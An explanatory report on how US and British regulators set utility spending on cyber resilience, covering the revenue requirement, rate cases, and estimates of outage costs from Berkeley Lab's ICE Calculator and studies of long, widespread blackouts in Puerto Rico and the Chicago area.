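# Valuing Infrastructure Outages to Set Spending on Cyber Resilience as AI Raises the Risk of Attack

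## Utility regulation and the security spending decision

Cyber resilience is a utility's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from a cyberattack while keeping service running or restoring it quickly. Utilities pay for measures such as separate control-room networks, staff who watch for intruders, spare equipment and practice at running a substation by hand. In most of the United States, a public regulator decides how much of the cost utilities may pass on to customers through their bills. When a utility asks for several million dollars to protect the computers that run its grid, the regulator has to decide how much spending is enough.

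The economic approach to a security spending decision is to compare the cost of the spending with the harm it avoids. This requires estimates of what an outage costs customers, how likely an attack is to cause one, and how much the spending lowers that likelihood. Artificial intelligence mostly affects the likelihood, since tools that help people find and exploit software flaws can make attacks cheaper to mount. Most of the evidence comes from electricity, where researchers have measured outages best, though water companies and pipeline operators face the same decision.

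Utilities' requests for security spending compete with many others. Walton (2026), in *US electric, gas utility rate requests spike to $4.5B in Q3*, reported a count by the advocacy group PowerLines in which third-quarter requests were more than double those of a year earlier. Regulators' staff review such filings line by line. Lutz (2026), in *FirstEnergy Ohio defends rate hikes ahead of public hearings*, reported that at the end of November 2026 the staff of Ohio's utility commission recommended steep cuts to a request from FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities. The cuts included more than $20 million in unattributed miscellaneous expenses and $394,000 for coffee service. A security budget is harder to judge than spending on coffee, because when security works nothing visible happens.

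### Why a regulator is involved at all

One set of wires can serve a city more cheaply than two or three competing sets. Economists call a business with this property a natural monopoly. Around 1900, rival companies strung duplicate networks of wire over lower Manhattan, but bankruptcy and takeovers soon left a single firm, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project's *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018). A monopoly can charge far more than its costs because its customers have no other supplier. Governments therefore allow the monopoly but regulate it. The company must serve anyone in its territory who can pay, and the regulator sets prices that should cover only its reasonable costs and a fair return to investors.

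Because utilities lack competition, they also win no customers by being safer. Someone who thinks their bank is careless can switch banks, but a household cannot switch electric companies and would have little way of knowing whether its company was careless. The regulator therefore has to decide on customers' behalf what safety is worth.

### The revenue requirement

Regulators do not start from the price of a kilowatt-hour. They first work out the total that the utility may collect from its customers in a year, which they call the revenue requirement. Jamison, in *Rate of Return*, sets out the standard formula, which in words is:

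Revenue requirement = operating expense + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating expense covers what the company uses up within the year, such as wages and supplies. Depreciation spreads the cost of long-lived equipment over the years of its use. The rate base is the investment on which the utility may earn a return, roughly what it paid for its equipment minus the depreciation that customers have already covered. The allowed return is the percentage paid to the people who financed the equipment. If half the money came from lenders at 5% and half from shareholders to whom the regulator allows 10%, the allowed return is 7.5%. The Wisconsin PSC's *Revenue Requirement*, a state commission's guide for its water utilities, uses the same components.

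Take an invented electric company with 200,000 customers and a rate base of $400 million. It wants to buy $8 million of security equipment that will last eight years, and to spend $1.4 million a year on people to monitor it. In millions of dollars, and leaving taxes unchanged for simplicity, the first year looks like this:

| | Before | With the security program |
|---|---|---|
| Operating expense | 120.0 | 121.4 |
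| Depreciation | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Taxes | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Return (7.5% of the rate base) | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| Revenue requirement | 180.0 | 183.0 |

The program adds $3 million, or $15 per customer per year. The return on the equipment shrinks each year as customers pay the equipment off, and over eight years it adds up to $2.7 million on top of the $8 million purchase price. Because investors could have earned 7.5% elsewhere, later payments are worth less to them, and the full $10.7 million is worth exactly $8 million at the time of purchase. Joskow and Schmalensee (2024), in *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S*, trace this method to a 1923 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis and note that it gives investors enough to put up the money without overcharging customers. The company recovers the $1.4 million it spends on staff but earns no return on it, so a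 utility has some reason to prefer equipment where either would do the same job.

Regulators settle these numbers in a rate case, which works much like a trial. The utility proposes new rates based on its costs in a chosen "test year". The commission's staff, a state consumer advocate and outside parties such as large industrial customers file evidence for or against the proposal. The commission then issues a decision, or approves a settlement among the parties, and divides the total among households, shops and factories. The new rates usually stay in force until the next case, which can be years away. A teaching handout from IPU-MSU (2017) describes the return as "authorized (not guaranteed)", so if the company's security costs jump between cases, the difference normally comes out of profit.

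A commission can also refuse to pass on to customers a cost that it finds unreasonable. In 2023, Georgia's commission refused to pass on $3.3 billion of the cost of two nuclear reactors. In a prudence review, the commission judges whether the spending was reasonable given what the company knew at the time.

All of this depends on the regulator understanding what the money is for, and Joskow and Schmalensee assume that the company always knows more about its costs than the regulator does. The gap is probably wider for security than for poles and transformers, because a utility that explained its weak points in public testimony would be helping attackers. Some commissions instead audit utilities and keep the sensitive details confidential. *Improving the Cybersecurity of the Electric Distribution Grid* (James, McGovern and colleagues, 2019) describes such arrangements in Florida, New York,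 Connecticut, Kentucky and Delaware.

### Who decides

In the United States the answer depends on which part of the grid needs protecting and on who owns it.

State public utility commissions regulate investor-owned local distribution companies, which served 71% of US electricity customers in 2017, according to Joskow and Schmalensee. A commission has three to seven members, whom the governor appoints in most states and voters elect in ten. Among 14 states that Joskow surveyed, commission staff ranged from 27 people in Vermont to 1,218 in California, and they usually oversee gas, water and telephone companies as well. Few of them are security specialists. In *Navigating U.S. Standards and Regulation for Digital Energy Systems* (2026), Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a federal research center, cites a 2021 government audit of six states that found dedicated cybersecurity staff at only three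 of their commissions. INL says commissions have paid the subject more attention since.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the transmission of electricity between states and wholesale sales of power. It also oversees the reliability of the high-voltage grid. It does not set retail prices, and it lists failures of local distribution equipment among the problems outside its responsibility. Distribution makes up 26% of the average bill and transmission 12%, and most of the rest pays for the power itself. A request to protect the control center of a local network will therefore normally go to a state commission, while the cost of protecting an interstate transmission line goes into rates that FERC oversees.

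The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit organization that writes the technical rules for the high-voltage grid. FERC can approve its proposals or order changes, and the standards FERC approves bind the companies that own, run or use that part of the grid. NERC and six regional bodies audit those companies and can fine them, subject to FERC's review, according to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*. NERC's security rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, leave out most local distribution. NERC can require a utility to do something but has no say over rates, so the utility has to recover the cost elsewhere.

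Some utilities have no shareholders. Cities and other public bodies served 16% of customers in 2017, and cooperatives, which their customers own, served 13%. At these utilities, a city council or an elected board usually approves both the security budget and the rates that pay for it, and state commissions often have no authority over either. Many of these utilities are small, and INL describes them as especially at risk because they often lack the money or expertise to apply complicated standards.

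Great Britain has one national energy regulator, the Office of Gas and Electricity Markets (Ofgem). It sets multi-year caps on the revenue of the companies that own the wires and pipes. Under 2018 regulations, Ofgem also oversees cybersecurity at the larger energy companies, jointly with the government's energy department. A British network company therefore deals with the same regulator about its security duties and the money to meet them.

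### What the money protects

A utility runs two kinds of computer system. Its office systems handle email, billing, payroll and customer records. Its operational technology monitors and controls physical equipment, such as breakers and pumps. An attacker who gets into the office systems can steal data or delay billing, which is expensive for the company and unpleasant for its customers, but the power can stay on. An attacker who controls the operational technology may be able to cause an outage.

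In practice, a utility's business systems and control systems are hard to keep apart. James and colleagues point out that access to the business systems can open a way into the control systems, that a single deceptive email may be the first step, and that intruders can spend months inside a network learning how it works. Utilities have also been connecting the two more closely as they automate. A regulator therefore cannot simply approve every item labeled "operational technology" and reject the rest. Better email security in the head office may do more to prevent an outage than new equipment in a substation. The useful test for any item is whether it makes an outage less likely or shorter.

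Another, older distinction is between reliability and resilience. Reliability is how rarely and briefly service fails under ordinary conditions, such as when a branch falls on a line or a transformer wears out. Utilities have tracked it for decades with averages such as the number of interruptions per customer. Resilience concerns rare, severe events, including hurricanes and cyberattacks. The essay *Electric Power Resilience*, in the online bulletin of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, divides resilience into the ability to keep working during such an event and the speed of recovery afterward. A company can partly substitute one for the other, since preventing more interruptions lets it spend less on managing them.

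Resilience is the more awkward purchase for a regulator. Customers should notice the effects of reliability spending within a few years, whereas in any given year they may get nothing from resilience spending except some peace of mind. Yet commissions have tended to lump the two together when they review proposals, according to a survey of their staff that the essay cites. Federal policy, meanwhile, has been moving toward resilience. Geller (2026), in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, describes a US cybersecurity strategy that has turned away from prevention in recent years. (CISA is the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

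### The benefit side

The revenue requirement shows what a security program costs customers. What they get in return is a smaller chance of a damaging outage. *Electric Power Resilience* puts the logic in a footnote. Suppose that electricity is worth U to a customer, that a long interruption happens with probability p, and that it does damage d. Service is then worth U − p × d on average. Anything that lowers p makes the service worth more, by the size of the fall times d. For a whole utility and a single year:

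Yearly benefit = fall in the probability of a successful attack × cost of the outage

If an attack on the company with the $3 million program would cost its customers $300 million, and the program cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 1%, the benefit is $3 million a year and the program just pays for itself. If the chance was only 0.2% and the program halves it, the benefit is $300,000 a year, a tenth of the cost. The equipment and the bill are the same in both cases, but the regulator's answer changes because the estimate of risk is different.

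The spending decision depends on the probability of an attack that interrupts service, which is much lower than the number of attempts might suggest. James and colleagues report that Connecticut's utilities see more than a million attempts a day to get into their systems, and nearly all of them come to nothing. Almost half the utility executives in a 2018 KPMG survey thought an attack was a matter of when, not if. They may well be right, but an attack expected once in ten years justifies a very different budget from one expected once in two hundred.

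The formula also omits spending that shortens an outage without making an attack less likely, such as spending on spare parts or on practice at manual operation. The benefit of this spending is the probability of the attack times the reduction in the outage's cost, so the same estimates can be used.

A regulator needs to know the cost of an outage, the likelihood of a damaging attack today, and how much of that likelihood the spending removes. The last two determine the fall in the probability of an attack. The basic measure of outage cost is the value of lost load (VOLL), the cost to customers of each unit of electricity they wanted and did not get.

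## The value of lost load and how it is measured

To calculate VOLL, an analyst divides what an outage cost customers by the unserved energy, which is the electricity they would have used if the power had stayed on:

VOLL = total cost to customers ÷ unserved energy

Suppose 1,000 homes, each drawing one kilowatt, lose power for two hours. The unserved energy is 2,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or 2 megawatt-hours (MWh). If the outage costs each household $10, the total is $10,000 and the VOLL is $5,000 per MWh, or $5 per kWh.

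The value of lost load is far higher than the price of electricity, which is well under 50 cents per kWh for most American households. The price roughly covers the cost of producing and delivering the power, but some uses of electricity, such as keeping food cold or running a medical device, are worth much more to people than that. In an outage people lose every use at once, so they cannot give up the least important ones first.

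VOLL differs from the cost per outage. A longer outage costs a customer more in total, but each extra hour usually costs less than the first, so VOLL falls as the outage gets longer. VOLL also depends on who loses power and when. A VOLL quoted without a duration and a type of customer is therefore hard to use.

People sometimes use "VOLL" to mean the cap on prices in a wholesale electricity market. In theory the two should match, because a cap set at the VOLL lets generators earn as much as customers would pay to stay connected. But regulators also use caps to limit bills and stop sellers from exploiting shortages. Texas capped wholesale prices at $9,000 per MWh until the end of 2021 and then lowered the cap to $5,000. A 2024 customer survey for ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, put the VOLL at a little over $35,000 per MWh.

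### Asking households

The simplest way to learn what an outage costs is to ask the people who would experience it. Households mostly lose convenience, which has no market price, so researchers ask them how much they would pay for a hypothetical backup service that prevented the outage.

The main US estimates come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a federal research center. *ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) describes how the lab's researchers choose two prices for each household, such as $5 and $10, and ask about one at a time whether the household would pay it to avoid an outage. Some respondents hear $5 first. If they refuse, their value is below $5 and the questions stop. If they accept, they hear $10, and their answer shows whether their value is between $5 and $10 or at least $10. Other respondents hear $10 first and get the $5 question only if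 they refuse. Economists prefer this to asking "how much would you pay?" because people tend to understate their value when they have to name a figure.

Each household's answers give only a range for what it would pay. But the researchers vary the prices at random, so they can see what share of households accepts each price. Plotting these shares against price gives a curve, and the area under it is the average value. For a 24-hour outage, 84.4% of households would pay $5 and 26.9% would pay $120, the highest price offered. Some of that last group might have paid more, so the method gives a lower bound on the average.

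Some people protest by refusing every price because they think the utility should pay. Berkeley Lab asked respondents who refused every price for their reasons and excluded the protests. It also excluded inconsistent answers, such as being willing to pay more to avoid a short outage than a long one. Together these made up 8% to 9% of household respondents. Excluding the protests raises the average because they would otherwise count as very low values. This is reasonable if the protesters do mind outages, but researchers have to judge whether they do.

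The structure of survey questions also affects cost estimates. Berkeley Lab's older data included two household surveys whose question structure produced lower estimates, and the lab removed them in a 2018 revision, according to its *ICE calculator recent updates*.

Researchers can also ask what payment a household would accept to go without power. This usually gives a higher figure than asking what it would pay to avoid an outage, because people want more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. A household that pays its bill already has a fair claim to the service, which favors asking what it would accept. But a respondent who imagines receiving money has little reason to keep the figure modest.

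### Asking businesses

Businesses keep accounts, so researchers ask them for the cost directly. Berkeley Lab's formula is:

Direct cost = value of lost production + costs caused by the outage − savings caused by the outage

A hypothetical bakery loses $3,000 of sales in an outage and makes up $1,000 of them the next day, so its lost production is $2,000. It also pays $200 in overtime to catch up and throws away $300 of dough, but saves $150 on ingredients and energy it did not use. The outage therefore costs it $2,350. Counting the full $3,000 of lost sales would overstate the damage, and many factories can make up a large share of their lost production later.

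Respondents went through the items for one outage and then estimated how the total would change for other outages. Many were clearly guessing. Larsen and colleagues found a spike of answers at exactly $5,000 for every outage length and suspect that respondents saw it as a convenient round number. They discarded 12% to 13% of business responses, including extreme outliers. This protects the average from mistakes but may also remove a few firms whose losses really were enormous.

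The sum of business losses can also differ from the loss to the economy. If a restaurant closes for the evening and its customers eat at another one across town, the second owner's gain offsets some of the first owner's loss, but surveys record only the loss. They also miss losses at firms that kept their power but could not get supplies from one that lost it. Larsen and colleagues think the offsetting gains matter only in a few sectors, such as shops and hotels, when an outage is short and local.

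### Estimating VOLL without a survey

A cheaper method divides economic output by the electricity used to produce it. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year and uses about 4 trillion kWh, so output is roughly $7.50 per kWh, or $7,500 per MWh. Analysts usually do this industry by industry. For households, they value lost leisure time, often at a fraction of the hourly wage.

This method needs only public statistics. It assumes that production stops completely and that lost output is never made up, which raises the estimate, but it leaves out spoiled materials and the cost of restarting, which lowers it. The method can badly underestimate the VOLL of an aluminum smelter. Smelting uses so much electricity per dollar of output that the estimate is very low, yet an outage of several hours can let the metal freeze in its cells and shut the plant for months.

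Analysts can also estimate the value of lost load from what customers spend on backup power. Suppose a generator costs a firm $100 a year for each kilowatt it can supply, and the firm expects five hours of outages a year. If it buys the generator, a kWh during an outage must be worth at least $20 to it ($100 ÷ 5). This method is attractive because the firm is spending real money, but the analyst has to guess how many hours of outages the firm expected, and a firm that fears one very long outage may buy a generator without caring much about short ones. Hospitals may buy generators because the rules require them. Families in rented apartments mostly cannot install one, so a household without a generator may still place a high value on its power.

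### The ICE Calculator

Berkeley Lab turns its survey results into a free online tool, the Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator. A user enters the number and kind of customers and the length of the outage, and the tool returns a cost. Utilities and regulators use it to judge spending on the grid. (The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, or NREL, has a different tool with which a single facility can work out its own losses, according to NREL's *New customer damage function calculator estimates costs of an electric grid outage*.)

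Version 1 of the ICE Calculator pooled surveys that utilities had run separately. *Updated Value of Service Reliability Estimates for Electric Utility Customers* (2015), by Sullivan, Schellenberg and Blundell, combined 34 datasets from ten utilities, collected between 1989 and 2012. The datasets contained more than 100,000 customer responses, according to Berkeley Lab's *New public private partnership to estimate power interruption costs* (2022). By the 2020s, critics complained that the surveys did not represent every region, provided little information on outages longer than 12 hours and predated the spread of working from home, and that many were more than 25 years old. Larsen, Eto and colleagues list these complaints in *Release of Updated ICE Calculator* (2025), slides filed with testimony before Missouri's utility commission.

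In 2021 Berkeley Lab and Resource Innovations, a consulting firm, began again with a single questionnaire for every utility. Version 2.0 came out in April 2025 with 11 surveys covering 24 service territories. Version 2.2 followed in February 2026 with 15 surveys and 30 territories, and rests on usable answers from 4,156 households and 5,287 businesses. (The count of territories is a little generous, since three Missouri utilities took part but only one of them had its customers surveyed.)

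Each respondent considered three of four outage lengths: up to 5 minutes, 2 hours, 8 hours and 24 hours. The outage began without warning on a summer weekday. Researchers then changed one detail, by moving the outage to winter or a weekend or by giving advance notice, and asked again.

The new surveys are more consistent than the old ones, but only 8.3% of households and 4.6% of businesses responded, even with payments of $20 to $100. Those who responded may care more about outages than those who did not. Households that had lost power in the past year valued avoiding a 24-hour outage at $56.85, compared with $46.08 for other households. If households with recent outages were also more likely to respond, the average is somewhat too high.

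The shortage of responses is most serious among the largest customers. Sites drawing more than 5,000 kilowatts use 48% of the electricity that goes to large business customers, but the researchers got only 35 of the 483 responses they wanted from these sites. An outage that shuts a few large plants could therefore cost much more or much less than the calculator estimates. The estimates also call for care because utilities paid for the surveys, and higher estimates help a utility justify investment on which it earns a return. However, consumer advocates sat on the advisory committee, and the questionnaires are public.

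### How the calculator turns answers into costs

The surveys cover only four durations, but a planner may need the cost of a three-hour outage in a town with many factories. Statisticians therefore fit a customer damage function, an equation that gives the cost of an outage to a customer based on the outage's duration, its timing and the type of customer.

Business costs are awkward to fit because so many firms report no loss at all. For a momentary outage 48% reported zero, and even for a full day 8% did. A school may lose nothing when the lights blink, while a factory may spend hours restarting its machines. The calculator therefore uses a two-part regression:

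Expected cost = probability that the cost is above zero × average cost when it is above zero

The first part estimates how likely a firm is to lose anything, based on the outage's duration, the firm's yearly electricity use, the day and time, whether the firm had warning, and whether it is a shop or a school. The second part looks only at firms with a loss and estimates its size from duration, electricity use, the price of power, warning, and whether the firm is in manufacturing or health care. If a firm has an 80% chance of some loss and loses $4,000 on average when it has one, its expected cost is $3,200.

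Version 1 used two parts for households as well. Version 2 uses one equation for them, because Larsen and colleagues thought it very unlikely that a household would place no value at all on having power. The equation has the form:

Household cost = exp(a + b × ln(duration) + c × ln(duration)² + other terms)

Duration alone cut the model's prediction error by 29%, on the measure the researchers used. All the other variables, including electricity use, income, backup generators, working from home and serious health conditions, together cut the remaining error by only about 1.5%. The calculator can therefore give a sensible average for a large group of homes but is a poor guide to any one of them.

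### What the calculator finds

These are the average results from version 2.2, in 2025 dollars:

| Length of outage | Home: cost per outage | Home: VOLL per MWh | Business: cost per outage | Business: VOLL per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | $1.83 | $20,590 | $548 | $358,000 |
| 2 hours | $10.91 | $5,030 | $3,571 | $100,000 |
| 8 hours | $26.62 | $3,070 | $7,708 | $52,000 |
| 24 hours | $56.66 | $2,180 | $13,878 | $31,000 |

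A business loses hundreds of times as much as a home per outage, partly because it uses much more electricity. Even per MWh, its loss is 14 to 20 times as high. VOLL falls steeply with duration for both groups, probably because much of the damage comes at the start. An outage can erase an afternoon's work on a computer in the first second, and a machine that stops needs restarting only once, however long the outage lasts. VOLL is very high for momentary outages because a modest cost is divided by a tiny amount of energy.

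Businesses lose less from outages at weekends, in the evening and at night, and when they have warning. Most users of the calculator are interested in storms and equipment failures, which happen at all hours, so an average over the year suits them. But an attacker can choose the hour, so for an attack meant to do damage, an average will be too low, and it is better to estimate the cost of an unannounced outage on a weekday morning.

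### How the new estimates differ from the old

The cost of an eight-hour outage to a household has risen slightly more than inflation. Sullivan and colleagues estimated it at $17.20 in 2013 dollars, which is about $24 in today's money, and the version 2.2 estimate is $26.62. The VOLL rose much more, from about $1,900 to $3,070 per MWh, because a similar loss is now divided by fewer kWh. The average home in the new surveys uses roughly 9,500 kWh a year, compared with 13,351 in the old ones. The cost of a momentary outage fell from $3.90 per home in 2013 dollars to $1.83 now.

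Business figures are harder to compare between versions because Version 1 used separate equations for small and larger firms, which gave values of about $267,000 and $12,900 per MWh, respectively, for an eight-hour outage. Version 2 uses one set of equations for all firms, after tests showed that separate sets improved the predictions very little. Its value of $52,000 lies between the old figures, but the value for a particular utility depends on its mix of firms.

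The new versions also differ from each other. After adjusting for inflation, household costs fell by 2% to 4% between version 2.0 and version 2.2. For businesses, the cost of a momentary outage fell by 15%, while the cost of a two-hour or eight-hour outage rose by 18% to 19%. Larsen and colleagues caution that both the respondents and the equations changed, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A regulator who used the April 2025 version would have seen its business figure for these longer outages change by almost a fifth within ten months.

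### The 24-hour limit

The surveys did not cover the cost of outages longer than a day or tell respondents how many other customers had lost power, so respondents presumably pictured a local fault. The calculator is therefore a tool for localized outages of up to 24 hours. Berkeley Lab has separate research on longer and more widespread ones.

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) applied the calculator to outage records from most US counties. They estimated that major outages cost an average of $67 billion a year from 2018 to 2024, and $121 billion in 2024, according to ORNL's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions*. In one rural South Carolina county, the estimated loss was almost $400 per household per outage. That is about seven times the calculator's figure for a full day, so the analysis probably extends the equation well past the range of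 the surveys. The national total may still be roughly right, but the parts that come from the longest outages are the least reliable.

### Official values elsewhere

Other governments use the same concept but measure it differently. The Texas figure of a little over $35,000 per MWh covers homes and businesses together. Berkeley Lab's eight-hour values combine to a similar figure, about $32,400, if homes use 40% of the electricity and businesses 60%, which is close to the US split. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two surveys use different questions.

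In Britain the most quoted figure is about £17,000 per MWh, from a 2013 study by the consulting firm London Economics for the government and Ofgem. It applies to peak hours on a winter weekday and is based on what households and small firms would accept as compensation, which tends to raise the result. In the European Union, a 2019 law requires any country that sets a formal target for having enough power plants to estimate a VOLL, and the EU's agency for energy regulators issued a common method in 2020. National estimates still differ several-fold.

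Using another country's value of lost load is risky because the estimate depends on the question asked, the time of the outage and the local economy, as well as on how much people dislike outages.

### The calculator in a rate case

California requires its large utilities to use the calculator when they compare the costs and benefits of their spending. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), one of these utilities, explained how it used the calculator in its 2027 rate case at a June 2025 meeting of the state's utility commission (CPUC). The slides are in CPUC's *California Public Utility Commission's SB 884 Guidelines* (2025).

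PG&E measures outages in customer minutes, each of which is one customer without power for one minute. It had been using a single system-wide average of $3.17 per customer minute, taken from version 1. In April 2025 a judge at the commission ordered it to add calculations that treat homes and businesses separately. With version 2.0, a minute without power costs $0.08 for a home and $23.11 for a business. PG&E then calculated an average for each part of its network from the share of customers there that are businesses.

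For customers on overhead lines, the average was $3.38 per customer minute with version 1 and $2.71 with version 2.0, a fall of 20%. Suppose a project would spare 10,000 customers a two-hour outage every year. That is 1.2 million customer minutes, worth about $4.1 million a year at the old value and $3.3 million at the new one. If the project cost $3.5 million a year, its benefits would exceed its cost with version 1 but not with version 2.0.

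How much the value of lost load (VOLL) affects a cost-benefit result depends on the size of the other costs and benefits. At the Michigan utility commission's *Undergrounding Technical Workshop* (MPSC, 2025), Peter Larsen of Berkeley Lab presented two studies of burying power lines. In the fishing town of Cordova, Alaska, avoided outage costs made up $64.6 million of the $68.7 million in benefits, and the result was more sensitive to the VOLL than to any other assumption. In Texas, the costs of burying all the lines would have exceeded the benefits by $21 billion, and the VOLL ranked fourth, behind the discount rate, the cost of the lines and their lifespan. Spending on cyber resilience is probably more like the Cordova project, since its main benefit is fewer or shorter outages.

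### One value or several

If a four-hour outage cuts off 60 MW of demand from homes and 50 MW from businesses, the unserved energy is 240 MWh for homes and 200 MWh for businesses, or 440 MWh in all.

A regulator with a single VOLL of $20,000 per MWh would estimate the cost at $8.8 million. With separate values of $3,000 for homes and $50,000 for businesses, the estimate is $0.72 million plus $10 million, or about $10.7 million. The two estimates are fairly close because the outage hit a fairly ordinary mix of customers. If all 110 MW had been homes, the single value would still give $8.8 million, while the separate values would give $1.3 million.

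The value of lost load also depends on how long the outage lasts. The values of $3,000 and $50,000 are close to the calculator's results for eight hours. Interpolating between its two-hour and eight-hour results gives about $3,900 for homes and $72,000 for businesses in a four-hour outage, which brings the total to about $15.3 million, well above either of the other estimates. A regulator who uses one number for every outage will undervalue the short ones and overvalue the long ones, at least up to a day.

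### Whose losses count

The value of lost load differs between customers, and a regulator who follows these values closely will spend more to protect some people than others. Households with incomes above $150,000 put the cost of a 24-hour outage at $63.77, and those below $50,000 put it at $49.31. The poorer households' cost is larger relative to income, at least 36% of a day's income compared with at most 16% for the richer households.

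A serious argument for using the figures as they are is that customers pay for protection through their bills. If a commission decides that poorer households value power as much as richer ones, it will spend more on their behalf than they said the protection was worth, and then charge them for it.

But what people would pay depends on what they can afford. Households where someone has a health condition that an outage could worsen value avoiding a 24-hour outage at $61.09, compared with $53.78 for other households. The difference of about $7 seems too small to cover the extra danger to someone on home oxygen. The Michigan workshop slides treat avoided illness and death as a benefit separate from customers' interruption costs, and a regulator who relies on the calculator alone will leave out these health benefits.

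Large users lose more per outage than small users but less per MWh. By the calculator's figures for a 24-hour outage, a business near the bottom of the range for electricity use loses about $158 per kWh, and one near the top loses about $38. For homes, the figures are about $10.60 and $0.80. Ranking projects by cost per customer therefore favors large users, while ranking them by VOLL favors small ones, so the choice of unit can change which neighborhood a utility puts first.

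In the parts of PG&E's territory with a high risk of wildfire, 91% of overhead-line customers are homes, compared with 88% elsewhere. That small difference lowers the value of a customer minute from $2.77 to $2.16, so an identical outage counts for 22% less in the high-risk areas. Larsen (2025), in *ICE Calculator 2.0*, a talk to state consumer advocates, pointed out that the calculator can also show costs relative to household income, and that this may change where investment seems most needed.

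These differences in value between customers matter less for some security spending than for other grid projects. A better-defended control center protects every customer it serves, so the values affect how much the utility spends but not whom it protects. The differences matter more when a utility decides which substations get new equipment first. For those decisions, a commission could keep separate values for homes and businesses, because the difference in their losses is large and mostly real, but give every household the same value regardless of income. This would lose little accuracy, since income explains very little of the variation between households.

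## What long and widespread outages cost

The ICE Calculator covers only local outages of up to 24 hours. An attack on a utility's control center could black out a whole region, and the outage could last for days if the attackers damaged equipment that takes time to replace. Multiplying the calculator's 24-hour VOLL by the unserved energy of the longer outage may therefore misstate its cost.

Multiplying the cost of a one-day outage by the number of days can greatly overstate the cost of a long one. Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the utility for Chicago and the rest of northern Illinois, serves about 9 million people and delivers roughly 240,000 MWh a day. If businesses use 60% of that, the 24-hour values give a cost of $4.7 billion for one day and $65 billion for two weeks. But the area's whole economy produces only about $25 billion in two weeks. Household inconvenience, which economists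 do not count as output, makes up just $3 billion of the $65 billion, so the estimated business losses are more than twice what businesses could have produced.

### Why the cost does not grow in step with time

Some losses, such as a bakery's spoiled dough, happen only once. People also adapt by moving in with relatives or shifting office work to another city. Both effects lower the cost per day as an outage goes on.

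Other losses begin only when stocks and batteries run out. Chilled food starts to spoil after four to eight hours, according to *Power Outages Cost More Than We Account For. Better Data Could Help*, an article in which the energy research group RMI criticizes VOLL for ignoring such thresholds. Chilean rules require mobile phone masts to have at least four hours of backup power and the core of the network to have 48, so a blackout that begins at noon could leave many phones without service by evening.

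A wide outage also stops suppliers at the same time as their customers. During the severe freeze in Texas in February 2021, power cuts shut down some of the wells, processing plants and compressors that fed gas to power stations, which further reduced the electricity supply. Golding, Kumar and Mertens report in *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization* that gas production in the state fell by 45% in four days.

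The best evidence on how these effects combine comes from Puerto Rico, where hurricanes have cut power for weeks. Baik, LaCommare and colleagues (2025), in *Estimates of the Economic Impacts of Long-Duration, Widespread Power Disruptions*, surveyed customers there and estimated that an island-wide outage would cost them about $1 billion for one day, $5 billion for 14 days and $29 billion for 30 days. The average cost per day therefore falls to about $0.36 billion over two weeks and climbs back to almost $1 billion over a month. Their customer damage function for households is:

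Household cost = (4.78 + 0.030 × hours without power)²

This gives $30 for one day, $221 for 14 days and $696 for 30 days. The curve for businesses is exponential and climbs more steeply in long outages.

The study had 739 usable responses, and its sample was not representative. Respondents pictured the one-day outage affecting one neighborhood, the 14-day outage a region, and the 30-day outage the whole island. Some of the steep rise at the end of the curve may therefore come from the larger area of the outage rather than its length. More than half the customers reported having a backup generator, so the curve probably does not fit places where few people have one.

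### A simulated blackout in Chicago

The most detailed estimate for the mainland United States is a 2025 study of the ComEd area in *Nature Communications*. Berkeley Lab led the work and ComEd paid for it. *Estimating the Economic Impacts of Widespread, Long-Duration Power Interruptions*, by Larsen, Baik and colleagues, explains the method, the Power Outage Economics Tool (POET), which combines a survey with a model of the regional economy.

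In the spring of 2022, the researchers asked ComEd customers to imagine a blackout that cut off every home and business within 20 miles. It began without warning, in summer for about half the respondents and in winter for the rest, and lasted 24 hours, three days or two weeks. In the scenario, the utility told customers within a few hours how long the outage would last. The researchers then asked people what they would do and what costs they would face, such as spoiled food, lost pay, hotel rooms and generator fuel.

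About half the respondents said they would sit out a short blackout by staying at home or closing their business. For a longer blackout, most households said they would leave home, while businesses said they would rent a generator or move their work to a place with power.

A survey of this kind cannot show what happens to a trucking firm in Indiana when its customers in Chicago close, so the researchers put the answers into a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates an economy as a set of linked markets. The model covers 38 industries in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Industries buy materials from one another and labor from households, households spend their earnings on what the industries make, and prices move until supply matches demand. The researchers cut the model's electricity supply, then added the disruption that surveyed customers had described, and compared the result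 with three normal months.

These are the losses of output (gross domestic product, or GDP) in the ComEd area when all of it loses power:

| Length of blackout | Loss of output | Share of three-month output | Loss from the electricity cut and price changes alone | Loss with twice as much backup power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $2.2 billion | 1.3% | $0.3 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 3 days | $4.3 billion | 2.6% | $0.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
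| 14 days | $17.1 billion | 10.4% | $4.9 billion | $15.2 billion |

Berkeley Lab's announcement of the study gave losses of $1.8 billion, $3.7 billion and $15.2 billion alongside the same percentages, but the dollar figures don't match the percentages. Normal output over three months is $165.2 billion, and 10.4% of that is $17.1 billion, not the announced $15.2 billion. The announced dollar figures almost certainly come from the version with twice as much backup power, so they understate the loss with the generators customers have now.

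Most of the loss comes from shortages that prices cannot relieve. In a working market, when a good becomes scarce its price rises, so buyers give up their least important uses of it and sellers bring in more. In a blackout, shops close, trains stop and thousands of families make their own plans at the same time. These uncoordinated responses account for 88% of the lost output in the one-day blackout and 71% in the 14-day one. A model that included only the electricity shortage and let prices adjust would leave out most of the loss.

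Wholesale trade and transport lose the most, while restaurants, food shops and hotels gain business. If only part of the area loses power, neighboring counties can take on some of the lost work, and a few gain overall. An attack that blacks out the whole region leaves no neighboring counties able to do this, so it can cost more than several local outages combined.

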